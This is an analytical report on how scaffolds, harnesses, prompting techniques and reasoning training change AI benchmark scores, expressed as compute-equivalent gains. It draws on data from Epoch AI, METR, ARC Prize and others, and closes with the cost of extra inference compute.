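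Outside instruction following, InstructGPT's gains varied by benchmark. The smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the full GPT-3 on two summarization benchmarks and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The same training gave little or no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

The choice of baseline causes further variation. WebGPT's gain of 13 comes from comparing two models that could both browse the web, one of which had seen few demonstrations and the other eight times as many. The gain therefore measures the value of the extra demonstrations. The value of the browser itself could be higher or lower.

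### The difficulty with scaffolds

The survey doesn't estimate the gain for most of the scaffolds it describes. In some cases, a model can't do the task at all without a scaffold. In others, it can attempt the task, but the researchers tested too few models without a scaffold to draw a curve.

In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several next steps, judges how promising each one is, and explores the best of them, going back when a line of reasoning fails. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, the search visited about 70 steps with four model calls at each. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took more than 100 times the compute of a single chain of thought. The search greatly improved the results, but Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate how much more training would have produced the same improvement.

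In Parsel, a model breaks a programming task into functions described in ordinary words, writes several versions of each function, and searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in the APPS benchmark, while neither AlphaCode nor OpenAI's Codex model solved more than 14.5%. That 11-point lead also cannot be converted into a compute equivalent without scores for a series of bare models.

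The only usable comparison with a bare model is for Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. LATS also searches through a tree of possible steps, but it can take actions between steps, such as running the code it has written. It decides which branch to explore next by combining the results of those actions with the model's own ratings and its reflections on earlier failures.

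Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that a model without a scaffold can attempt in a single answer. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting. If GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, the compute-equivalent gain is above 10. LATS generated five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice per candidate, once to write it and once to reflect on it. It therefore used up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the inference of a single answer.

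The tenfold ratio is an estimate, because OpenAI hadn't published the training compute of either model. Davidson and colleagues used common guesses of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. GPT-4 probably also had better data and training methods than GPT-3.5, which would make the true gain larger. One short coding benchmark is also a narrow basis for judging scaffolds, which developers mostly use for longer tasks.

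Comparing two scaffolds on the same model is a better test. Both systems can attempt the task, so neither scores zero by default. Researchers also don't have to guess the model's training compute or wonder whether a larger model had better data. If the tools and budget are the same too, any difference beyond chance comes from how the scaffold organizes the work.

This gives only a difference in points. To convert it to a compute-equivalent gain, researchers would have to run the weaker scaffold on several models with known training compute and find how much more training compute would close the gap.

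Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from replacing an older scaffold, ReAct, with LATS. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 15 points apart with plain prompting, so they took 15 points to be worth a tenfold increase in compute. The 39-point difference between the scaffolds is then worth a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call the estimate very uncertain because it extrapolates from only two models. It also assumes that ReAct's scores would rise with compute at the same rate as scores from plain prompting, which may not be true.

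### Prompting techniques on newer models

Many developers now train their models to show their working, so there is less to gain from asking for it in the prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. Each model was given the problem alone, the problem with the instruction "Let's think step by step", and the problem with worked solutions from the dataset, which is the original chain-of-thought method. The last column gives the best score with worked solutions, across several numbers of examples and ways of extracting the answer.

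| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Worked solutions (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral, a model specialized for mathematics, scored about 10 points lower with worked solutions, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain for Mathstral on this benchmark has fallen below 1. Qwen lost only about a point, although Pushkin and colleagues report a larger loss in their text, which gives its best score as 83.4% rather than the 87.6% in their results table. Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, still gained 13 points from worked solutions and 14 from the short instruction.

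Pushkin and colleagues suggest that worked examples distract a model that already reasons well, because the model has to imitate someone else's style and format as well as solve the problem. Examples that Mathstral had written itself hurt its performance much less, which fits this explanation.

Their results also show how easily better formatting can be mistaken for better reasoning. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3% when a simple rule searched its output for the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when the researchers instead asked it to state its final answer as a number. With sixteen examples, the first score rose to 81.1% and the second fell slightly, to 84.5%. A researcher who used only the rule would have credited the extra examples with a 78-point gain, although they only taught the model where to write the answer.

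Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, seems to have found the opposite, but the baseline must have been close to an answer with no working. On GSM8K and MATH, a chain of thought raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 by 54 to 68 points. The 7B Qwen model already scores nearly 89% on GSM8K when it can answer freely, which leaves no room for a gain that large over that score.

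The two studies suggest that working through a problem still helps a great deal in mathematics, but that these models mostly do it without being told. A newer model's score therefore already includes the benefit of the 2022 chain-of-thought prompt, and adding the old gain to that score would count it twice.

The benefit also remains concentrated in certain tasks. Kurtulush found improvements of 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on the harder ARC science questions. Some of the models may have seen those questions in training, so the small effect could partly reflect memorized answers. But the result is consistent with a larger analysis by Sprague and colleagues of more than 100 papers and 20 datasets. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews their work, a chain of thought helped most on tasks with a strongly symbolic or compositional structure,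 and direct answers were about as good in several other settings.

None of these models had the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1, and there is little evidence about models that do. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several prompts and sampling settings on gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort. Average scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, this difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. It seems likely that "think step by step" adds little to a model that already produces thousands of words of reasoning, but this test can't establish that because it covered only one model and one small benchmark.

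Prompts can still matter in longer tasks, where they are part of the scaffold and tell the model which tools it has, how to keep track of its work and when to stop.

### Same model, different scaffold

Much more of the data that Davidson and colleagues wanted is now available. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real problems in Python projects, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in the test setup. It reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for this benchmark in February 2026. If a new model tested after that date scores higher than an old one tested before it, some of the rise could come from the upgrade unless both models used the same version.

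The evaluation organization METR found no such effect. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. It normally uses one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest several possible actions and vote on them before each step. Critics had wondered whether the AI companies' own coding scaffolds, which the companies have put far more work into, would give much longer horizons.

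METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. To allow for chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

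A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result, because raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. A more plausible reason is that people usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex and correct them as they go, while METR's tasks run without human help. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do further work, although no user was there to reply. METR also used GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had tuned for Codex, which might have done better.

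Claude Code made a large difference to the same model on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team behind the benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's general scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. The team later corrected grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%, but the 36-point difference was there before the corrections.

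*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), has a similar comparison for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on this coding benchmark. CAIS used both Codex and Terminus-2, a general scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

| Model | Benchmark | General scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% | +36 |
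| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CORE-Bench | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Bench | 51% | about 42% | almost −10 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% | +12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% | +15 |

Opus 4.1 scored higher than its successor when both ran in CORE-Agent, but much lower when both ran in Claude Code. A curve fitted to the two models' CORE-Agent scores would slope downwards, as it did in the failed calculation on Aqua, so it would give no sensible gain for Claude Code. The CORE-Bench team suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

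METR's result favours the second explanation, at least in part. If Opus 4.5 depended heavily on Claude Code, it should have done poorly in ReAct too. It did not, perhaps because ReAct is so simple that it constrains the model very little. Much of the 36-point gain may reflect a poor match between Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent. But the tasks also differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.1% in Codex, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 model scored in Terminus-2. As in the LATS comparison, a small model in a better scaffold beat a larger model in a weaker one. If we knew the training compute of both models, their ratio would give a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain from using Codex instead of Terminus-2. We'd still have to check whether the nano model learned from a larger one, because its own training compute would then leave out some of the training that contributed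 to its ability.

Scaffolds might matter less as models improve, since a strong model can plan and check its work unaided. The GPT-5.4 scores fit that pattern, but the Claude scores do not. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered this prediction and tested it directly on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. Starace ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in ReAct and in two more structured scaffolds. One divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other wrote a full plan and then carried it out.

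The prediction failed. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, and 6 points for GPT-5.5. Differences in this gap between model families were larger than any steady trend with model ability.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault, and it halves to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. ReAct also had a web browser in place of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had. Between those two scaffolds, which had identical tools, the confidence intervals were clearly separate in only one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier tasks. Much of the largest gap could therefore come from the tools. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off to save money, so the results may not apply to the way people usually run these models.

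Tuning a scaffold by hand can also matter. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of it, and 62.2% with much more.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed, so a model can finish a game and still lose points for taking extra actions.

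ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, designed its Standard harness to treat every company's models alike. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to decide what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system for managing context, which is the text and other information available to the model at each step. This system preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the history when a game gets long.

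| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter cut the cost from about $26,000 to about $17,000, and Astra used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved in both. The Provider Adapter improved results with less inference, whereas LATS and Tree of Thoughts used far more inference to achieve their gains.

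OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

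ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's claim that the harness caused a poor score, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing this. The explanation is also plausible because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

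Changing the harness clearly raises the score a lot on this benchmark, but we can't say how much training compute that improvement is equivalent to. ARC Prize reports two scores for one model, trained with one amount of compute. From these we can calculate d in the previous section's formula, the size of the improvement, but not b, the rate at which more pretraining would raise the score in the Standard harness. If a tenfold increase in compute added 37 points, the compute-equivalent gain would be 10. If it added 10 points, the gain would be about 5,000 (this report's arithmetic).

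We can't get the slope from the scores of earlier models (0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol), because companies such as OpenAI now rarely publish training compute, which we need to place the models along the axis. A line through the scores would also mix the effect of compute with that of OpenAI's other improvements between releases.

An S-shaped curve wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the gain either, because Astra's scores are so close to the top of the scale. If the steepness k is 1, as in the previous section's example, going from 62.7% to 98.6%, Astra's result at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, would be a gain of about 5,000. Going from 62.7% to 99.9%, its result at high effort in the same harness, would be a gain of about 2.4 million (this report's arithmetic). The 1.3-point difference between those two results could easily be chance, yet it would change the estimated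 gain by a factor of about 450.

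## How much pretraining compute was reasoning training worth?

Reasoning training probably improved the first reasoning models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, at least on difficult mathematics and science questions. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published this estimate in August 2025. It is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 100 times. The developers of those first models had probably spent little on reasoning training. Developers have since spent far more, so the gains of later models come partly from additional compute, not only from better software.

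### What the training changes

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, and the model makes several attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 points, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

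If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better results when they permanently dropped any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts.

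Reasoning training changes which methods a model tends to use. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared its solutions to 240 questions before and after the training. The model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before and 2.66 after. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies across 16 answers, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

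About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. More samples from the original model might have included those strategies. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training adds abilities or only draws out existing ones.

Reasoning models also generate many more tokens. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

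### The estimate for o1 and Claude

Epoch AI estimated that o1 at high reasoning effort had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The estimate used the sigmoid method described earlier, with a curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other OpenAI reasoning models. It also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for the two model families were broadly similar, with gains between 1x and 100x and a central estimate of around 10x.

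The size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark, even for one model. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Which benchmark shows the larger gain also varies by company. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH Level 5.

Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. This seems doubtful, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a 26-fold gain for the Transformer over the LSTM in small models, and the gain was still growing with scale.

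Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could try to separate the effects of training and longer thinking. It divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it. The two effects were roughly equal. Since they multiply, a total gain of 10 would be about 3.2 from training times 3.2 from longer thinking (this report's arithmetic).

This split is only rough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than its predecessor even without extended thinking, so the "training" part includes some benefit from longer answers. It also includes anything else Anthropic improved between the two models. But a model without reasoning training might not have benefited from the extra tokens, in which case part of the gain attributed to longer thinking is due to the training. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the philosopher Toby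 Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make productive use of longer outputs.

### How general the gain is

Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which it had suitable pairs. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks with little improvement included GeoBench, in which the model guesses a photograph's location, and a test of creative fiction.

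A likely explanation is that developers can easily check and reward a mathematical answer, but can't easily check whether a story is good. This doesn't explain every result, because reasoning models also did better on VPCT, a benchmark that involves images. And on AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that is known for good writing and that OpenAI probably trained with more compute.

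The 10% figure probably makes the gain look more general than it is, because benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, and reasoning training works best on these. The results of Cheng and colleagues are another reason for caution. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. But on many other tasks, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

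### How far to trust the figure of ten

Epoch AI compared o3 with GPT-4o, although it wasn't sure GPT-4o was the right plain model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. If so, Epoch AI chose the right model for o3.

It can be hard to find a baseline model that hasn't benefited from reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI notes that V3 had itself learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1. Comparing the two would understate the gain from reasoning training, because V3 already had some of that gain.

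The curves were fitted to few data points, and some models may have seen the test questions during training. Better pretraining methods also make the fitted curve too steep, and the resulting bias could be large. Suppose two GPT models differed tenfold in compute, and better pretraining methods were worth another factor of three. The tenfold increase in compute would then appear to have the effect of a thirtyfold increase. If the same pattern held along the whole curve, an estimated gain of 9 should be about 26 (this report's arithmetic).

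A better-controlled distillation experiment by Boizard and colleagues provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. It implied compute-equivalent gains of roughly 4 to 7 on open-ended mathematics for all but the smallest model, which is consistent with that estimate. However, its models were much smaller and learned from a teacher instead of through reinforcement learning.

### How much training compute the gain took

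If a tenfold gain required ten times as much training compute, reasoning training would be no more efficient than extra pretraining. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models in its sample most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their plain counterparts. Even at the full 20%, a ninefold gain is 7.5 times what the extra training compute explains (9/1.2, this report's arithmetic). So nearly all of the gain in these early models came from something other than extra training compute.

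OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much compute it used for o1's reasoning training, so Josh You of Epoch AI looked at similar models in May 2025. The table combines his figures with one from Khatri and colleagues and two from the coding company Cursor.

| Model | Compute for reasoning training | Share of the base model's pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
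| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | not given | over 100%, counting all post-training |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | not given | about 570%, counting all further training |

The table's figures for Microsoft and Nvidia leave out a large part of the compute, which went into training other companies' models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft and Nvidia first fine-tuned their own models on reasoning generated by those models.

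The two DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero is a sister model of R1 that DeepSeek trained without the initial fine-tuning. Its 3.75% seems to be a share of GPU-hours, whereas the 20% for R1 is an outside estimate based on about 2 trillion generated tokens. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP would widen the gap, because chips spend most of reinforcement learning generating text, which uses them less efficiently. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their maximum speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. Both figures are still consistent with at most about 20% extra compute.

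### Why the cheap gains could not last

Compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly after o1. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months later. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reports another tenfold increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to xAI, Grok 4's reinforcement learning ran "at pretraining scale".

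Josh You pointed out in 2025 that this rate could continue only while reasoning training was a small part of the total. Once it caught up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, its growth would have to slow to that of training compute as a whole, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

At some companies, reasoning training has since overtaken pretraining in compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and states that 85% of the compute went into further training. If the other 15% was Kimi's pretraining, this report calculates that Cursor's further training used about 5.7 times as much compute as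 that pretraining.

These are a company's claims about its own products, and not every developer has changed its spending this much. Pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Post-training took about nine days, including time spent comparing settings. For the fine-tuning stage alone, the developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs. Estimates of training compute usually leave out such experiments, and reasoning training may need many of them.

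Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI could do this while reasoning training still took little compute. Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

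Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about 9. OpenAI probably lacked the time, experimental compute or training data to apply the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

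This account shouldn't be treated as a second measurement of the gain. Epoch AI calls its tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data. The saving is also a downward gain, while the figure of 9 for o1 was an upward gain, so the two need not be equal.

Epoch AI adds that, with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training compute is only 1% of pretraining compute, tripling it raises total training compute by about 2%. The next table, calculated for this report, is based on the assumption that tripling post-training compute is always worth exactly as much as tripling pretraining compute. The last column shows this threefold gain divided by the factor by which total training compute increases.

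| Post-training compute as a share of pretraining, before tripling | Increase in total training compute | Gain beyond the increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 times | 2.9 |
| 10% | 1.2 times | 2.5 |
| 100% | 2 times | 1.5 |
| 570% | 2.7 times | 1.1 |

In the first row, the developer only spent more on an existing method, yet almost all of the gain looks like software progress, compared with almost none in the last row. The extra gain came from moving compute to a stage that had received too little of it, which a developer can do only once.

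Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months (this report's arithmetic). A forecaster who measured software progress during those months and assumed the rate would continue would overestimate future progress.

### Better methods and more spending

To separate the two, researchers need to know how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute when the method stays the same. Khatri and colleagues studied this in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted this curve to the share of mathematics problems that a model solves:

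R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores closely followed the prediction.

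Using more reinforcement learning compute moves a model along its curve, while a better method changes the curve itself. If a new method halves C_mid without changing A or B, reaching any given score takes half as much reinforcement learning compute, an efficiency gain of 2. xAI made a similar distinction for Grok 4 when it credited new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold improvement in compute efficiency. If that improvement came on top of the tenfold increase in compute since Grok 3, effective compute for reinforcement learning rose 60-fold, and only the factor of six was software progress (this report's arithmetic).

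Some improvements instead raise the ceiling, A. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method would never reach 0.55 with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain at that score has no finite value. But the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had added their other improvements, so the gain also depends on the rest of the training method.

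Adding compute to an unchanged method eventually stops helping. Khatri and colleagues put B at about 2 for their best method, ScaleRL. At that value, the model makes 50% of its total improvement by C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid (this report's arithmetic). These figures apply to one model and one set of training problems. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling.

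Other measurements give a more mixed picture:

- OpenAI's chart for o1 showed its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning, according to figures that Epoch AI takes from Ord. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis.
- Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that accuracy on the training problems rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on problems it had not seen in training.
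- Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of predictions from a fitted curve depended on the mix of training problems and on the subject.
- Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted results in two video games at up to 100 times the compute, but only after replacing raw scores with a rating based on which system won more often. They doubt that every task has such a law.

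Reasoning training methods have probably improved since o1. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's scores rise more than twice as steeply with compute as those of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. These experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so we can't infer from them how much OpenAI's methods have improved. Developers have also created more varied training tasks, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the progress.

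None of these curves expresses the gain as an amount of pretraining compute. To measure that, researchers would have to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the results so far suggest that a given amount of reinforcement learning isn't always worth the same amount of pretraining. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learn more efficiently, but that the advantage levels off. With equal compute, a 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of a 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps.

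### The lack of estimates for newer models

Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for a reasoning model released in 2026. Meta came close with Muse Spark when it fitted scaling laws to small models and found that its new pretraining methods could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. But for reinforcement learning, it reported only how accuracy rose with the number of training steps.

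Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 would make a better pair than GPT-4o and o1, because Cursor built both on the same pretrained model. But Composer 1 had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison would mostly measure the effect of doing 20 times as much of it. Cursor also measured the improvement on an internal benchmark, so an outside researcher would need scores on that benchmark from several plain models with known training compute to work out how much pretraining the improvement was worth.

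## Does a gain count as software progress if it needs more inference compute?

A compute-equivalent gain compares only training compute, so a method that uses fifty times as much inference compute per answer can have the same gain as one that uses no extra. Both count as software progress if we want to know how much training a developer can avoid. If we want to know how much work a fixed number of chips can do, the first method counts for much less, and it may even reduce the amount they can do.

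### Trading training compute for inference compute

Developers can often replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse. For example, a small model that makes many attempts at a problem may do as well as a larger one that makes a single attempt. In an early study, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined this tradeoff across five techniques. For most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, they expected that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

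They thought extra inference compute could replace much more training compute if a program can check the answers with little compute, as in coding. There, 100,000 to a million times as much inference might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. They had little confidence in this estimate because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data.

The amount of inference compute needed to offset a cut in training compute also depends on how skilled the system is. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs for the board game Hex that search ahead through possible moves and run a neural network at each position. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much inference compute to offset a tenfold cut in training compute, while strong ones needed about 13 times as much to offset a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, no amount of training could replace the search.

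Whether training or inference uses more compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Training GPT-3 took about as much compute as generating a trillion tokens with it. But if 300 million people each made one 1,000-token query a day, they would use 110 trillion tokens in a year. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that generating those tokens would take about ten times the compute needed to train a model of GPT-3's size optimally. A developer with that many users has a good reason to limit the compute used per answer. It can still run a version that uses more compute for a few customers or for its own AI research.

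### What a tenfold gain costs to run

A larger model also needs more compute to run, so we should compare the enhanced model's inference compute with that of the larger model that would match its performance. For short texts, compute per token is proportional to model size, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains. In compute-optimal training, parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, so ten times the training compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10), which needs about 3.2 times as much compute per token.

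More generally, suppose an enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of G and multiplies the inference compute per answer by m. This report's own formula for its running cost is then:

Running cost relative to the matching larger model = m/√G

If the result is below 1, the enhancement is cheaper to run than the extra pretraining it replaces.

According to Epoch AI's token counts in the previous section, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as its predecessor. If the compute-equivalent gain was about 10, running it with extended thinking takes 6 to 19 times as much compute as running the larger model that would match its performance.

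Suppose a company's chips can run 60,000 AI researchers using the plain model, where one "researcher" is the compute needed to answer a fixed number of questions a day. The table, calculated for this report, shows how many researchers the same chips can run with each kind of improvement.

| System | Tokens per answer | Compute per token | Compute per answer | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
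| Plain model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Larger model with ten times the pretraining compute | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 19,000 |
| Extended thinking, low estimate | 20 | 1 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Extended thinking, high estimate | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1,000 |

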